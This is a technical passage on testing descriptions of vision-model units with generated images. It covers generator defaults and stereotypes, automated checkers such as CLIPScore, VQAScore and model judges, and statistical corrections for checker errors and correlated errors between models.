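| "realistic photo of [concept]" | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

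SDXL's images were more varied than Stable Cascade's with every prompt. But the close-up prompt, which CoSy uses for ImageNet networks, gave SDXL's least varied images. The team chose this prompt for its images' similarity to real photographs, a criterion that can favour uniform sets, since 50 copies of a very typical photograph would have a high average similarity to the real ones. "Photo of" scored almost as well on realism (0.71) and gave the most variety (0.84), although the differences between prompts are small compared with those between classes.

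Kopf and colleagues found no correlation between how broad a word was and how similar its generated images were, although a broad description should produce more varied images than a narrow one. They tested only two chains of words, which started at "ladybug" and "pug" and rose through increasingly general categories to "entity". Still, the result suggests that a test of "animal" may include little more variety than a test of "pug". Scenes may have the same problem, since words such as "field" and "forest" recurred in the prompts that gave the least varied images in *MineTheGap* (2025).

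### Why other seeds give the same answer

In the earlier test with six classes and ten seeds, Kopf and colleagues found a mean AUC of 0.998 and an average within-class image similarity of 0.88. "Beer bottle" had the most varied images (similarity 0.80), the lowest mean AUC (0.992) and the largest variation between seeds. With only six classes this may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if varied images are a harder test of a unit.

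A seed sets only the random noise the generator starts from, so if 98% of the cookies it draws with one seed are round, about 98% will be round with any other. Comparing seeds therefore can't reveal a default that they all share.

For the same reason, 50 near-copies tell the tester less than 50 varied images. Survey statisticians have a formula for samples whose members resemble each other:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

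Here ρ is the share of the variation in the unit's response, across the whole concept, that comes from details the default holds fixed. If ρ is 0.2, 50 images are equivalent to about 4.6 independent ones, and 5,000 images are equivalent to only 5. The cosine similarities above can't substitute for ρ, because they describe how CLIP represents the images, and a unit may respond to different details. The formula is also optimistic because it assumes the default is a random draw from the concept, whereas generators produce the typical version.

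### Real and generated images of 41 concepts

CoSy's similarities lack a baseline from real photographs, which also resemble each other within a class. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) provide one for other concepts in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*. They collected 50 to 120 real images for each of 41 concepts, including textures ("striped"), materials ("leather") and objects ("steeple"), and generated 200 images per concept with each of three generators.

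The team compared the real and generated images using concept vectors. A concept vector is a direction in a network layer's activations. One way to calculate it is to subtract the layer's mean response to unrelated images from its mean response to images of the concept. If the real and generated images were interchangeable, their vectors would point the same way, apart from sampling error. The table shows averages over the concepts, using the last two blocks or convolutional layers of four image classifiers. It also shows how similar the images are to each other in CLIP.

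| Images | Similarity to the real concept vector | Similarity with each other in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.743 |
| FLUX | 0.541 | 0.858 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.539 | 0.911 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.588 | 0.876 |

The generated images were more alike than the real ones, and their vectors only partly matched those of the real images. The match varied widely by concept and generator. For "cloister" it was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 but 0.39 with GPT-Image-1, and for "cast iron" no generator exceeded 0.31.

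Astolfi and colleagues also split each set into two random groups of equal size and compared the groups' vectors. Agreement increased with group size for both real and generated images, but it was higher for generated images at every size. The generated images' vectors converged quickly, but on a different direction from the real images' vectors, so a tester who saw only the generated images might mistake their agreement for reliability.

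These differences can change an explanation. The team estimated how much "spotted" contributed to a classifier's recognition of Dalmatians. The average contribution was 0.171 with real images, but between 0.018 and 0.032 with generated images. The contributions of most concepts changed less, with a mean absolute difference of about 0.04.

Some of the mismatch probably comes from the prompts. The texture prompt, which the team also used for materials such as metal, encouraged "rich, colorful surfaces", but real metal is often plain grey. Both prompts also asked for different angles or perspectives, but the sets were still uniform. A generator draws each image separately, so every image gets the same request for variety.

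The study did not test single units, and its results can't be converted into an error rate for them. With the subtraction method, each entry in a concept vector is one unit's mean response to the concept minus its mean response to other images, which is the MAD before division by the standard deviation. Suppose three units have entries of 3, 4 and 0 with real images and 3, 0 and 4 with generated ones. The cosine similarity is 9/25, or 0.36, although the first unit responds identically to both sets. A low similarity means that some units in the layer respond differently, but it doesn't show which ones. A high similarity can also mislead, because the measure ignores the vector's length. If every unit responded twice as strongly to generated images, the similarity would still be 1.

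### Defaults for people

Researchers have studied defaults most closely in pictures of people. Several audits in 2023 used prompts that named a profession but no gender or race. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Bianchi and colleagues found that the images exaggerated existing gender and racial disparities, and that asking for the opposite of the stereotype had only a limited effect.

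Recent generators still default to stereotypes. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu et al., 2026) contains 1,831 sets of three prompts: a neutral one, one requesting a stereotype and one requesting its opposite. Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of the neutral images and the opposite in 5%. The stereotype rate is higher than it would be for ordinary prompts, because the benchmark includes only scenes where Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype, about 39% of the candidates. Better prompt adherence doesn't remove the problem, since GPT Image 2 had the highest average stereotype score of the four generators tested even though it matched the prompt in 99.6% of neutral images.

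The defaults differ between generators. In *BAFIS* (2026), Playground v2.5 drew about 70% male faces for direct English prompts about occupations, while FLUX.1-dev was close to even. All the models favoured white skin. Wording may matter too. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), the percentage of men varied across five phrasings with a standard deviation of 9.6 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But each phrasing had only 20 images, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for an occupation split evenly between men and women.

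Pictures of objects can also have a demographic default. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), objects generated from neutral prompts looked most like those generated for middle-aged, white or male people. With SDXL, they looked most like the objects generated for men.

### A "suit" unit that needs a man

Suppose a unit responds only to men in suits and a labelling method calls it "suit". The generator draws a man in 48 of 50 images, much as it did for ties in the SAIA experiments. The table compares this unit with two others, using the earlier illustrative AUCs of 0.98 for images that fit the unit and 0.47 for images that don't.

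| Unit responds to | "suit" | "man in a suit" | "woman in a suit" | "man in a T-shirt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Men in suits | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Men | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

The "suit" images can't separate the three units. Generating them with other seeds wouldn't help, since the second unit's AUC would vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.014. Checking the images by eye wouldn't help either, because every one contains a suit. Images of women in suits reveal the mistake, and images of men in T-shirts show whether the unit responds without a suit.

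The generator may fail to follow the prompt that matters most. Dai and colleagues found that where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, 97% of requests for the stereotype succeeded, compared with 54% of requests for its opposite, and another 31% of the images for those opposite requests showed the stereotype instead. Every image they sampled for "a woman mover helping with relocation" showed a man. If 31% of the images for "woman in a suit" showed men in suits, the second unit would score 0.63 on them instead of 0.47, still far below the 0.98 of a true suit unit. The comparison would therefore still work at this error rate, but it would fail if the generator drew men every time.

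### Varying the prompt

The simplest remedy is to use many prompts instead of one. In *GRADE*, pooling six prompts raised SDXL's diversity score from 0.46 to 0.59. Half of the prompts put the concept somewhere unusual, such as a cookie in a volcano crater. A drawback is that generators sometimes leave the concept out, as happened in 92 of 1,000 images sampled from all 12 generators. *GRADE* doesn't give separate figures for ordinary and unusual settings, so it's unclear how many of these omissions the unusual settings caused.

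LINE's random camera angles and lighting can vary the viewpoint, but they leave the object's colour, material and shape to the generator, so five images of a table might show the same wooden table from five angles. The added words can also make the images match the prompt less closely, as Zaigrajew and colleagues found for very abstract concepts.

A language model can list attributes that belong to the concept itself. Teotia and colleagues used Llama 3.1 to suggest attributes for 30 everyday objects, such as "glass" and "metal" for a table, and to add them to prompts one at a time. They told it to skip unnatural combinations, and removed attributes that are hard to see in a picture, such as age. The final list had 494 attributes, about 16 per object.

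Generators handled colours, materials and patterns well when the prompt named them. By default they drew passenger aircraft and wooden tables, but some could draw military aircraft and glass tables on request. Yin and colleagues likewise found that naming the colour removed 74 to 90% of the difference between fast and slow generators. Generators were less reliable with other attributes. All of them struggled to draw upside-down bowls, and FLUX.1-dev struggled to draw boats on land. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't specify the wing position, but often failed to do so when the prompt asked for closed wings.

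Suppose a tester replaces 50 images of "table" with five images each of ten kinds of table. If 90% of the original images showed wooden tables, a unit that responds only to wooden tables would score 0.93 on the original set and 0.52 on the varied set, where one kind in ten is wooden. But if the generator fails to draw three of the ten kinds, the score of a unit that responds to all tables drops from 0.98 to 0.83. Varying the prompt therefore reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and the balance depends on which attributes the tester chooses.

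Reporting a separate score for each kind of table makes this trade-off easier to manage. Low scores for every kind except wood would suggest that the description is too broad. If only the glass-table prompts score low, the tester can check whether those five images actually show glass tables.

It may also help to generate extra images and keep a balanced subset. Yin and colleagues chose 32 images from up to 128 so that their colours matched those of a slower generator, which made the difference measured by human annotators 10 to 35% smaller. A neuron tester could instead aim for an even mix of attributes, choosing the images before measuring any activations. Selection can't add variety that the generator never produces, and filtering for typical images would remove the unusual ones the tester needs.

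## Checking the images with captioners, detectors and question-answering models

A person can spot many drawing errors at a glance, but testing 2,000 units with 50 images each means checking 100,000 images. Testers can do most of that work with a checker, a model that tests whether an image shows what its prompt describes. Researchers built most checkers to compare image generators, so published accuracy figures usually come from longer prompts than "curly dense coat". Many of these figures are rank correlations with human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the checker ranks the images in the same order as people do, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

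### Image-text similarity

CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and of the whole prompt. It takes little compute and works for any short phrase.

It also agrees poorly with people's ratings. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) lists correlations of 0.17, 0.30 and 0.06 on three sets of rated images. *KnowVis* (2026) reports correlations of at most 0.22 on prompts that need factual knowledge, and negative ones for formal science.

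CLIP's weak sensitivity to word order explains some of this, but it matters less when a description has only one noun. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.54 for texture but 0.29 for shape, so CLIPScore may be adequate for "striped" but not for "small round beards". The tester also has to choose a cut-off. Most CLIPScores in that study were between 0.25 and 0.5, so a small change in the cut-off would change whether many images pass.

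### Object detectors

A detector marks where each object is, which makes it better than CLIPScore at counting and judging positions. *GenEval* (2023) reported that its detector-based verdicts agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, while pairs of annotators agreed on 88%. On 860 images where five annotators were unanimous, GenEval agreed with them on 91% and CLIPScore on 87%. GenEval also gives a reason for each failure, such as "stop sign not found", so a tester can trace mistakes.

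GenEval's detector recognizes only the 80 COCO categories, which don't include beards. Newer detectors accept an object's name as text. *EPIC* uses one of these, SAM3, and labels each requirement "satisfied", "uncertain" or "violated". For most objects, a score of at least 0.65 counts as satisfied and one below 0.35 as violated. A neuron tester could use the same labels and look only at the uncertain images. But these detectors still need an object to find, and "white areas" doesn't name one.

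### Captions written without the prompt

A captioner describes the image without seeing the prompt, and the tester compares the caption with the prompt. *Bongard-RWR+* (2025), which generated pictures for visual puzzles, suggests discarding images whose captions omit key elements of the prompt. Because the prompt can't influence the caption, a long beard is less likely to pass as the short one requested. The caption may also mention things that weren't in the prompt.

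However, captions leave things out. "A man smiling at the camera" doesn't indicate whether he has a beard, so a strict comparison would discard good images. The wording can also differ, so someone has to decide whether "whiskers" counts as "beard".

There is little direct evidence on how well this method agrees with human judgments. Kasaei and colleagues tested a BLIP-2 score that they describe as comparing a generated caption with the prompt, and found that it correlated with human judgments at 0.25 for colour and 0.55 for texture. But Ramos and colleagues class BLIP-2 with similarity scores like CLIPScore, so these figures may not apply to captions.

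### Questions taken from the prompt

*TIFA* (2023) checks an image against its prompt using questions. A language model writes questions and expected answers from the prompt, a visual question-answering (VQA) model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match. For "a red car and a green bench", the questions might ask whether there is a car, whether there is a bench, and what colour each one is. If the image had the colours swapped, two of the four answers would match and the score would be 0.5.

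The result depends on the questions, which may miss part of the prompt or be ambiguous. Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG, 2023) splits the prompt into small separate claims and derives the questions from them. *DreamSync* (2023) describes these questions as atomic, distinct, unambiguous and valid. DSG also records which questions depend on others, so an image without a car gets no credit for the car's colour.

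Kamath and colleagues replaced TIFA's right-or-wrong marks with the probability that the VQA model gives to the expected answer. They tested this version, Soft-TIFA, on their benchmark GenEval 2 by measuring how well its scores separated images that people judged correct from those they judged wrong. Soft-TIFA reached an AUC of 94.5%, compared with 91.6% for TIFA.

DSG and Soft-TIFA assume that the right answer to every question is "yes". Ramos and colleagues found that this assumption fails for negated prompts. If the prompt is "a lake with no boats" and the question is "Are there boats on the lake?", a correct image gets the answer "no" and a low score. Soft-TIFA's accuracy on negated captions was 19%, which is below chance.

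Their own method, DEPICT, has the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone. It then scores the agreement:

agreement = P(yes | image) × P(yes | prompt) + P(no | image) × P(no | prompt)

If the probability of "yes" is 0.05 in both cases, a checker that scores an image by the probability of "yes" gives it 0.05, while one that scores agreement between the two cases gives it 0.05² + 0.95², or about 0.91. Changing only the scoring rule raised accuracy on negated captions to 88%.

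### The probability of "yes"

VQAScore is the probability that a visual question-answering model assigns to "yes" as the answer to a single question, "Does this image show [the prompt]?" *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduced the score and reported that it agreed with people better than earlier methods did on five text-to-image benchmarks.

The next table gives the newest comparison, in which Ramos and colleagues ran every checker on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. The first three columns are rank correlations with human ratings on three benchmarks.

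| Checker | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF | Accuracy on negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 35% |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 19% |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 85% |
| DEPICT | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 87% |

VQAScore's performance depends as much on the underlying model as on the method. With its original 2024 model, its correlation on GenAI-Bench was 0.55. The newer model also handles word order far better than CLIP. On Winoground, VQAScore matched both captions and both images correctly in 75.5% of cases, while CLIP did little better than chance.

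Accuracy also depends on the kind of error. Kasaei and colleagues measured these correlations on images from older generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.

| Checker | Colour | Shape | Texture | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| TIFA | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| DSG | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

None of the 12 checkers compared was best on every kind of prompt. ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, was the best for shape, with a score of 0.52. Generators also have trouble with shape, so someone testing the description "small round beards" can expect more bad images and less reliable checks.

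### Multimodal models as judges

A tester can also give a general-purpose multimodal model the image and the prompt and ask whether they match. Such models can follow detailed instructions, but they still miss errors. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) collected 750 prompts and generated an image for each. They then edited the images to add errors, such as a blue ball instead of the red one in the prompt, and people checked the edits. A reliable model should score the edited image lower than the original.

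GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 often missed errors in images when Khan and colleagues tested them as judges, and in some settings they missed over half. They did better when they compared two images side by side. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score, so a tester should read the explanations as well. Khan and colleagues excluded very obvious errors from the test, so a judge would probably do better at noticing that a bird feeder is missing from a garden.

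In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a model judge and human annotators agreed on 66.5% of 415 image judgements. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Some of the disputed prompts asked for edits to an existing image, which neuron tests seldom do.

People disagree about ratings, which limits how closely any checker can match them. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), the best automatic score had a correlation of 0.31 with people's overall ratings, but different people's ratings had a correlation of only 0.42 with each other. Checkers also disagree with one another. *JoLT* (2026) compared nine on the same images and found a mean correlation of 0.245.

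### How a checker goes stale

A checker is trained on the images available at the time, but generators keep changing afterwards. Kamath and colleagues call the resulting mismatch benchmark drift. They had three people judge each image that eight generators produced from GenEval's prompts, then compared the percentage judged correct with GenEval's own score.

| Generator | Released | GenEval | People |
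|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The figures differ by about 3 points or less for the two oldest generators, but by 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Kamath and colleagues give the example of dining tables, which COCO photographs usually show from above with chairs or people around them. GenEval's detector mislabelled a newer generator's dining table as a bench. *EPIC*'s audit found the same pattern in 2026. Of 227 images that GenEval had failed, GPT-5.5 judged 190 correct. The audit covered only failed images, so it doesn't show what share of all correct images GenEval fails.

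VQA models also become less reliable judges as new image generators appear. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three Qwen models from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each agreed well with people about images from generators released before it, but less well about images from later ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people declined less, possibly because small questions are easier to answer about an unfamiliar kind of image.

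A tester who still uses SDXL loses little by keeping an old checker. But if the tester upgrades only the generator, the checker may reject correct images and make the new generator look worse than it is.

### Estimating the rendering rate

Two numbers describe an imperfect checker. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of correct images that it passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of wrong images that it fails. If q is the rendering rate, then

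pass rate = q × Se + (1 − q) × (1 − Sp)

Suppose that 60% of the images are correct (q = 0.6), and that the checker passes 90% of the correct images (Se = 0.9) and rejects 80% of the incorrect ones (Sp = 0.8). Correct images that pass then make up 54% of all images, and incorrect images that pass make up 8%, so the pass rate is 62%. Of the images that pass, 0.54/0.62, or about 87%, are correct.

A tester who knows Se and Sp can solve the equation for q:

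q = (pass rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here that gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 0.6. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The same checker is much less useful when the generator draws a concept badly.

| Rendering rate q | Pass rate | Correct among passed images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 99% |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 87% |
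| 0.30 | 0.41 | 66% |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 33% |

At q = 0.1, two thirds of the images that pass are wrong. Filtering therefore works worst for hard-to-draw descriptions, which need it most.

The estimate of q is also noisy, with a standard error of about 0.10 for 50 images and a true q of 0.6. The standard error grows as Se + Sp approaches 1. When the sum equals 1, the checker passes correct and wrong images equally often, and the formula divides by zero. An estimate below 0 or above 1 may be due to chance or to wrong values of Se and Sp.

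A person has to label some images to measure Se and Sp. Published figures are a poor substitute, because an agreement rate of 83% is compatible with many combinations of Se and Sp, and a correlation measures only the order of the scores. For instance, Soft-TIFA ranks images well, but its average score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on whole prompts was 44.6, and people judged 31.0% of the images fully correct.

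Both numbers also vary by concept and generator. If Sp were really 0.7 in the example above, a pass rate of 62% would imply a q of 0.53. A tester with thousands of descriptions could group them by type, such as objects, textures and shapes, and label a sample from each group.

### Discarding, weighting or reporting both

The simplest way to use a checker is to discard the images that fail. In the running example, a true description has an AUC of 0.98 on correct images and 0.47 on wrong ones, so at q = 0.6 the unfiltered score is 0.78. Filtering raises the share of correct images to 87% and the score to 0.91, which is above the 0.85 scored by the roughly right rival description in the earlier example. To keep 50 images, the tester has to generate about 81.

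Another option is to keep every image and weight it by the probability that it is correct, which is 0.87 for an image that passes and 0.16 for one that fails. This gives a score of 0.88, slightly worse than discarding the failed images, because they still count a little. VQAScore's probabilities could serve as weights directly, but Kasaei and colleagues found that scores from VQA models are often close to 1, so many images would get almost the same weight.

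A better weighting uses the failed images to correct the score. If p is the share of correct images among those that pass and f is the share among those that fail,

AUC(shown) = [(1 − f) × AUC(passed) − (1 − p) × AUC(failed)] / (p − f)

With p = 0.87, f = 0.16 and AUCs of 0.91 and 0.55, the formula gives a score of 0.98 on correctly drawn images. It assumes that the checker's verdict is unrelated to the unit's response, both among correct images and among wrong ones. That assumption can fail if the checker and the generator tend to make the same mistakes.

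Reporting the scores with and without the failed images requires the fewest assumptions. The table shows what a tester would find in three cases, with the same checker and q = 0.6. In the third case, the unit responds to water, which appears in 95% of images whether or not the generator drew the boat correctly.

| Unit and description | All images | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description is true | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
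| Description is unrelated to the unit | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Water unit labelled "boat" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A clear gap between passed and failed images is evidence that the concept itself matters. A high score on the failed images suggests that the unit responds to something else. Deleting the failed images would lose this information. If almost no images pass, it is fairer to report that the test couldn't be run than to reject the description.

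### Filtering keeps typical images

Discarding images that fail the check also changes the mix of correct images that remain, because a checker recognises typical examples more easily than unusual ones. Suppose that 20% of the correctly drawn birds are in flight, and that the checker passes 95% of the perched birds but only half of the flying ones. Flying birds then make up about 12% of the correct images that pass. The filter has made the default perched pose more dominant, so a unit that responds only to perched birds will look more like a general bird unit.

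This preference can be strong in filters for training data. *BlendFusion* (2026) tells its filter to keep only images that are "EASY to caption accurately" and to reject extreme close-ups and pictures dominated by one texture. In a neuron test, those rules could remove most correct images for "white areas" and many of the images that CoSy's "close up" template produces. *Gen-n-Val* (2025) keeps images with one intact subject, seen from one view against a plain background. That reduces added context, but a unit that depends on the usual surroundings might then respond weakly.

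Choosing the highest-scoring images is an even stricter filter. According to *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (2024), generating three to nine images and keeping the one with the best VQAScore raises human ratings. This is useful for making one good picture, but a neuron test also needs varied images.

A filter can even make added context more common. If a detector recognises dining tables more readily when there are chairs around them, chairs will appear in a larger share of the images that pass than of the original set. A unit that responds to chairs but is labelled "dining table" would then score higher. A tester can check for this by comparing how often chairs appear before and after filtering.

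### Looking for unrequested content

Questions generated from the prompt "boat" are about boats, so an image of a boat that also shows water passes TIFA, DSG and VQAScore. Detecting added context requires a check that doesn't depend on the prompt.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) does this for visual style. A model answers the same four yes/no questions about every image, whatever the prompt was, to find styles that nobody requested. A neuron tester could ask a fixed set of questions about water, people, grass, buildings and sky, as well as objects that usually appear with the described concept. Free-form captions can suggest other objects that the tester didn't think of.

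*EPIC* checks images for forbidden objects. A detector may mistake all or part of a requested object for a forbidden one, such as an orange car for an orange. *EPIC* therefore ignores a detection if it almost completely overlaps a requested object whose description contains the forbidden object's name.

When a check finds water in an image, recording the water is more useful than discarding the image. If 95% of the boat pictures contain water, discarding them would leave hardly any. The tester can use the record to sort the images for the crossed comparison of boats and water.

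### Agents that look at their own images

An interpretability agent can inspect images while it investigates a unit. MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, introduced this approach for vision models in 2024. Its multimodal language model writes short Python programs that generate or edit images, run those images through the network and display the results. SAIA, the agent from the earlier experiments with ties, builds on MAIA's tools.

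An agent that suspects a preference for men might describe an unclear figure as a man. To reduce this kind of confirmation bias, SAIA has a separate captioning tool, which uses GPT-4o. In the tool's instructions, Li and colleagues call it "blind to the current hypotheses list", so the caption shouldn't favour the agent's hypothesis.

The blinding may be incomplete. The agent gives the tool a title for each image, and the example in the instructions uses the generation prompts as titles. If GPT-4o receives the title "a dog sitting on a couch", it may be more likely to mention a couch. Li and colleagues don't specify whether the captioner receives the titles. Neutral titles such as "image 1" would avoid the problem. The agent also decides when to use the tool, so some images may never get an independent caption. SAIA's final test sends its twenty images to the model under study without this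 check.

Inspection by an agent is also slow. Each round of SAIA takes 10 to 20 minutes, and a ten-round run costs about $3. Stammer and colleagues made a MAIA-style agent affordable by first narrowing thousands of units to a few dozen. They still recommend that a person check the names the agent proposes, which is feasible for so few units.

### Published tests rarely filter their images

The main published tests of neuron descriptions, CoSy, SIEVE and LINE, pass generated images to the network without automatically filtering out bad ones. Kopf and colleagues used CLIP to choose CoSy's prompt template, which can improve the images on average but doesn't catch individual failures. Ji and colleagues added a verification step in SIEVE, but it removes descriptions rather than images.

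Lad and colleagues also describe no check of the images in their test on digital twins of macaque neurons. They had a language model turn each hypothesis into 15 detailed image descriptions, which Imagen 4.0 then drew. Their main measure counts only the image with the strongest response, so an image that doesn't match its description can determine the score if the neuron happens to respond most strongly to it.

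Filtering is common in work that uses generated images for training or benchmarks. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, for example, uses Gemini to remove training images that don't match their prompts, giving it only the prompt and the image. Someone testing a neuron description could add the same step before recording any activations, then calculate the AUC or MAD as usual.

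## When one model checks another

A filter helps only if the checker detects the generator's errors. Suppose a generator draws a long beard for "small round beards" because web captions seldom mention a beard's shape. A checker that learned from similar captions may accept the picture for the same reason. This is a correlated error, one that both models tend to make on the same images. A check adds evidence only to the extent that the two models' errors are independent.

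Bayes' rule makes this exact. If a share q of the images is correct, then after an image passes the check,

odds that it is correct = q/(1 − q) × Se/(1 − Sp)

As before, Se is the checker's pass rate on correct images, and 1 − Sp is its pass rate on wrong ones. The second rate has to apply to the wrong images that this generator makes from this description. In the previous section's example, Se was 0.9 and the checker passed 20% of the wrong images, so a pass multiplied the odds that an image was correct by 4.5. If both models associate the description with the same scene, the checker might pass 60% of the wrong images, and a pass would multiply the odds by only 1.5. At 90%, the factor would be 1, and the check would provide no information about whether the image was correct.

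| | Independent errors | Shared expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong images that pass | 20% | 60% |
| Pass rate | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Correct among passed images | 87% | 69% |
| AUC of a true description on passed images | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Estimate of q if the tester assumes Sp = 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Shared expectations raise the pass rate, which makes the generator look better than it is. They also leave the true description's score at 0.82, below the roughly correct rival's 0.85.

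Published accuracy figures may not reflect errors that both models miss. Khan and colleagues, for instance, tested judges on errors they had added to finished images, following a list of error types. A checker could catch most of these and still accept a flawed picture that looks normal to both models.

### Shared encoders and training data

The most direct cause is a shared component. For example, SDXL and CLIPScore both encode the prompt with CLIP-type models. If CLIP encodes two different prompts almost identically, SDXL will generate much the same picture for both, and CLIPScore will give that picture almost the same score for either prompt.

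Tong and colleagues used this kind of "erroneous agreement" in the search for CLIP's failures described earlier. Their system, MultiMon, found 14 kinds of failure, such as failing to distinguish a shelf with a few books from one with many. Two of the researchers then judged generated images without knowing whether each pair came from MultiMon or the baseline. The generators failed more often when CLIP's encodings were more alike.

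A checker with a different text encoder avoids the shared component but may still make the same error. Of 27 MultiMon inputs, about 70% also failed on DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 encoder, and about 70% failed on DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary one. The 27 inputs came from the figures in the paper's first version, so the rate may be lower for less striking examples. Tong and colleagues suggest that the encoders' training data have common blind spots. The overlap is only partial, since their search on T5 found failures that CLIP didn't have, such as mixing up ambiguous pronouns.

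Two models that share no components can still make correlated errors if they share training data. The captioned photographs that train a generator to put water under boats can bias a checker in the same way. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) concerns checkers that favour typical images. Its instructions for a judge model include "Do not reward images for being more realistic or typical." Testers could copy that sentence, but it may not remove a preference the model acquired in training.

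### Captioners that mention what they expect

A captioner that isn't given the prompt can still share the generator's learned associations. Researchers call it object hallucination when a caption mentions an object that isn't in the picture. The CHAIR test counts such objects by comparing captions with the labels of COCO photographs. Another test, POPE, uses yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Some of these questions are about absent objects that usually appear with the ones present.

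In *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on five multimodal models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The POPE column gives the F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and falls when a model answers "yes" for absent objects or "no" for present ones.

| Model | Captions with an absent object | Mentioned objects that are absent | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8% | 23.7% | 80.0 |
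| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0% | 14.7% | 82.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 37.6% | 12.7% | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 40.8% | 9.7% | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 52.4% | 10.1% | 88.5 |

About half of the captions from Qwen3-VL, the newest of the five, mention an object that isn't in the image, although nine in ten of the objects it mentions are present. The captions were detailed, and each extra object is another chance for a mistake. Shorter captions would probably contain fewer false objects but leave out more real ones. Larger models may also do better.

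In a neuron test, a captioner's most harmful hallucinations are those that match the prompt. If the prompt is "a dining table with chairs" and the generator leaves out the chairs, the captioner may still mention them because dining tables usually have chairs.

Missing parts cause the same problem. According to *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), vision-language models often report that an essential part of an object is visible when it has been removed from the image. Image generators often draw incomplete objects, so a checker might approve pictures of cars without wheels for a test of a unit that responds to wheels.

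### Checkers that see the prompt

A question-answering checker reads the description it is supposed to test, and that text can sway its answer. Li, Cheng and colleagues measured this by pairing images with false statements, such as a red car with text calling it blue. Qwen3-VL answered 75.6% of open questions correctly in the team's own benchmark, Conflict-VQA, but only 60.3% of yes/no questions in an existing one, PhD-icc. LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.2% and 27.7%, respectively. The team suspects that the yes/no format, which VQAScore also uses, makes it easier for text to override the image, though the two benchmarks also differ in their images and questions.

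The team read off the most probable answer at each layer of LLaVA-1.6 and found that many wrong answers had been right in earlier layers, before later layers replaced them with the one given in the text. The main change in the late layers was towards the text in 85% of the failures and towards the image in 89% of the successes. Restoring the earlier answer when the model seemed to be discarding it raised Qwen3-VL's yes/no accuracy to 63.7%, but most of the errors remained.

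A checker's question, such as "Does this image show small round beards?", suggests an answer without asserting it, so these error rates from false statements are probably higher than those in a neuron test. But *Improving Alignment in LVLMs with Debiased Self-Judgment* (2025) found a related effect without false statements. A model judged whether its own sentences were faithful to an image, then judged the same sentences with the image removed. The two sets of scores had a moderate positive correlation, suggesting that its verdicts depended partly on the text alone. However, even an unbiased judge would produce some correlation, because plausible sentences are more often true.

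Testers can look for this effect in their own checker. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) replaces the image with a black image or an unrelated one to test whether a judge's verdict depends on the image. If a checker gives "small round beards" a high probability of "yes" on a black image, its verdicts on real images deserve little trust.

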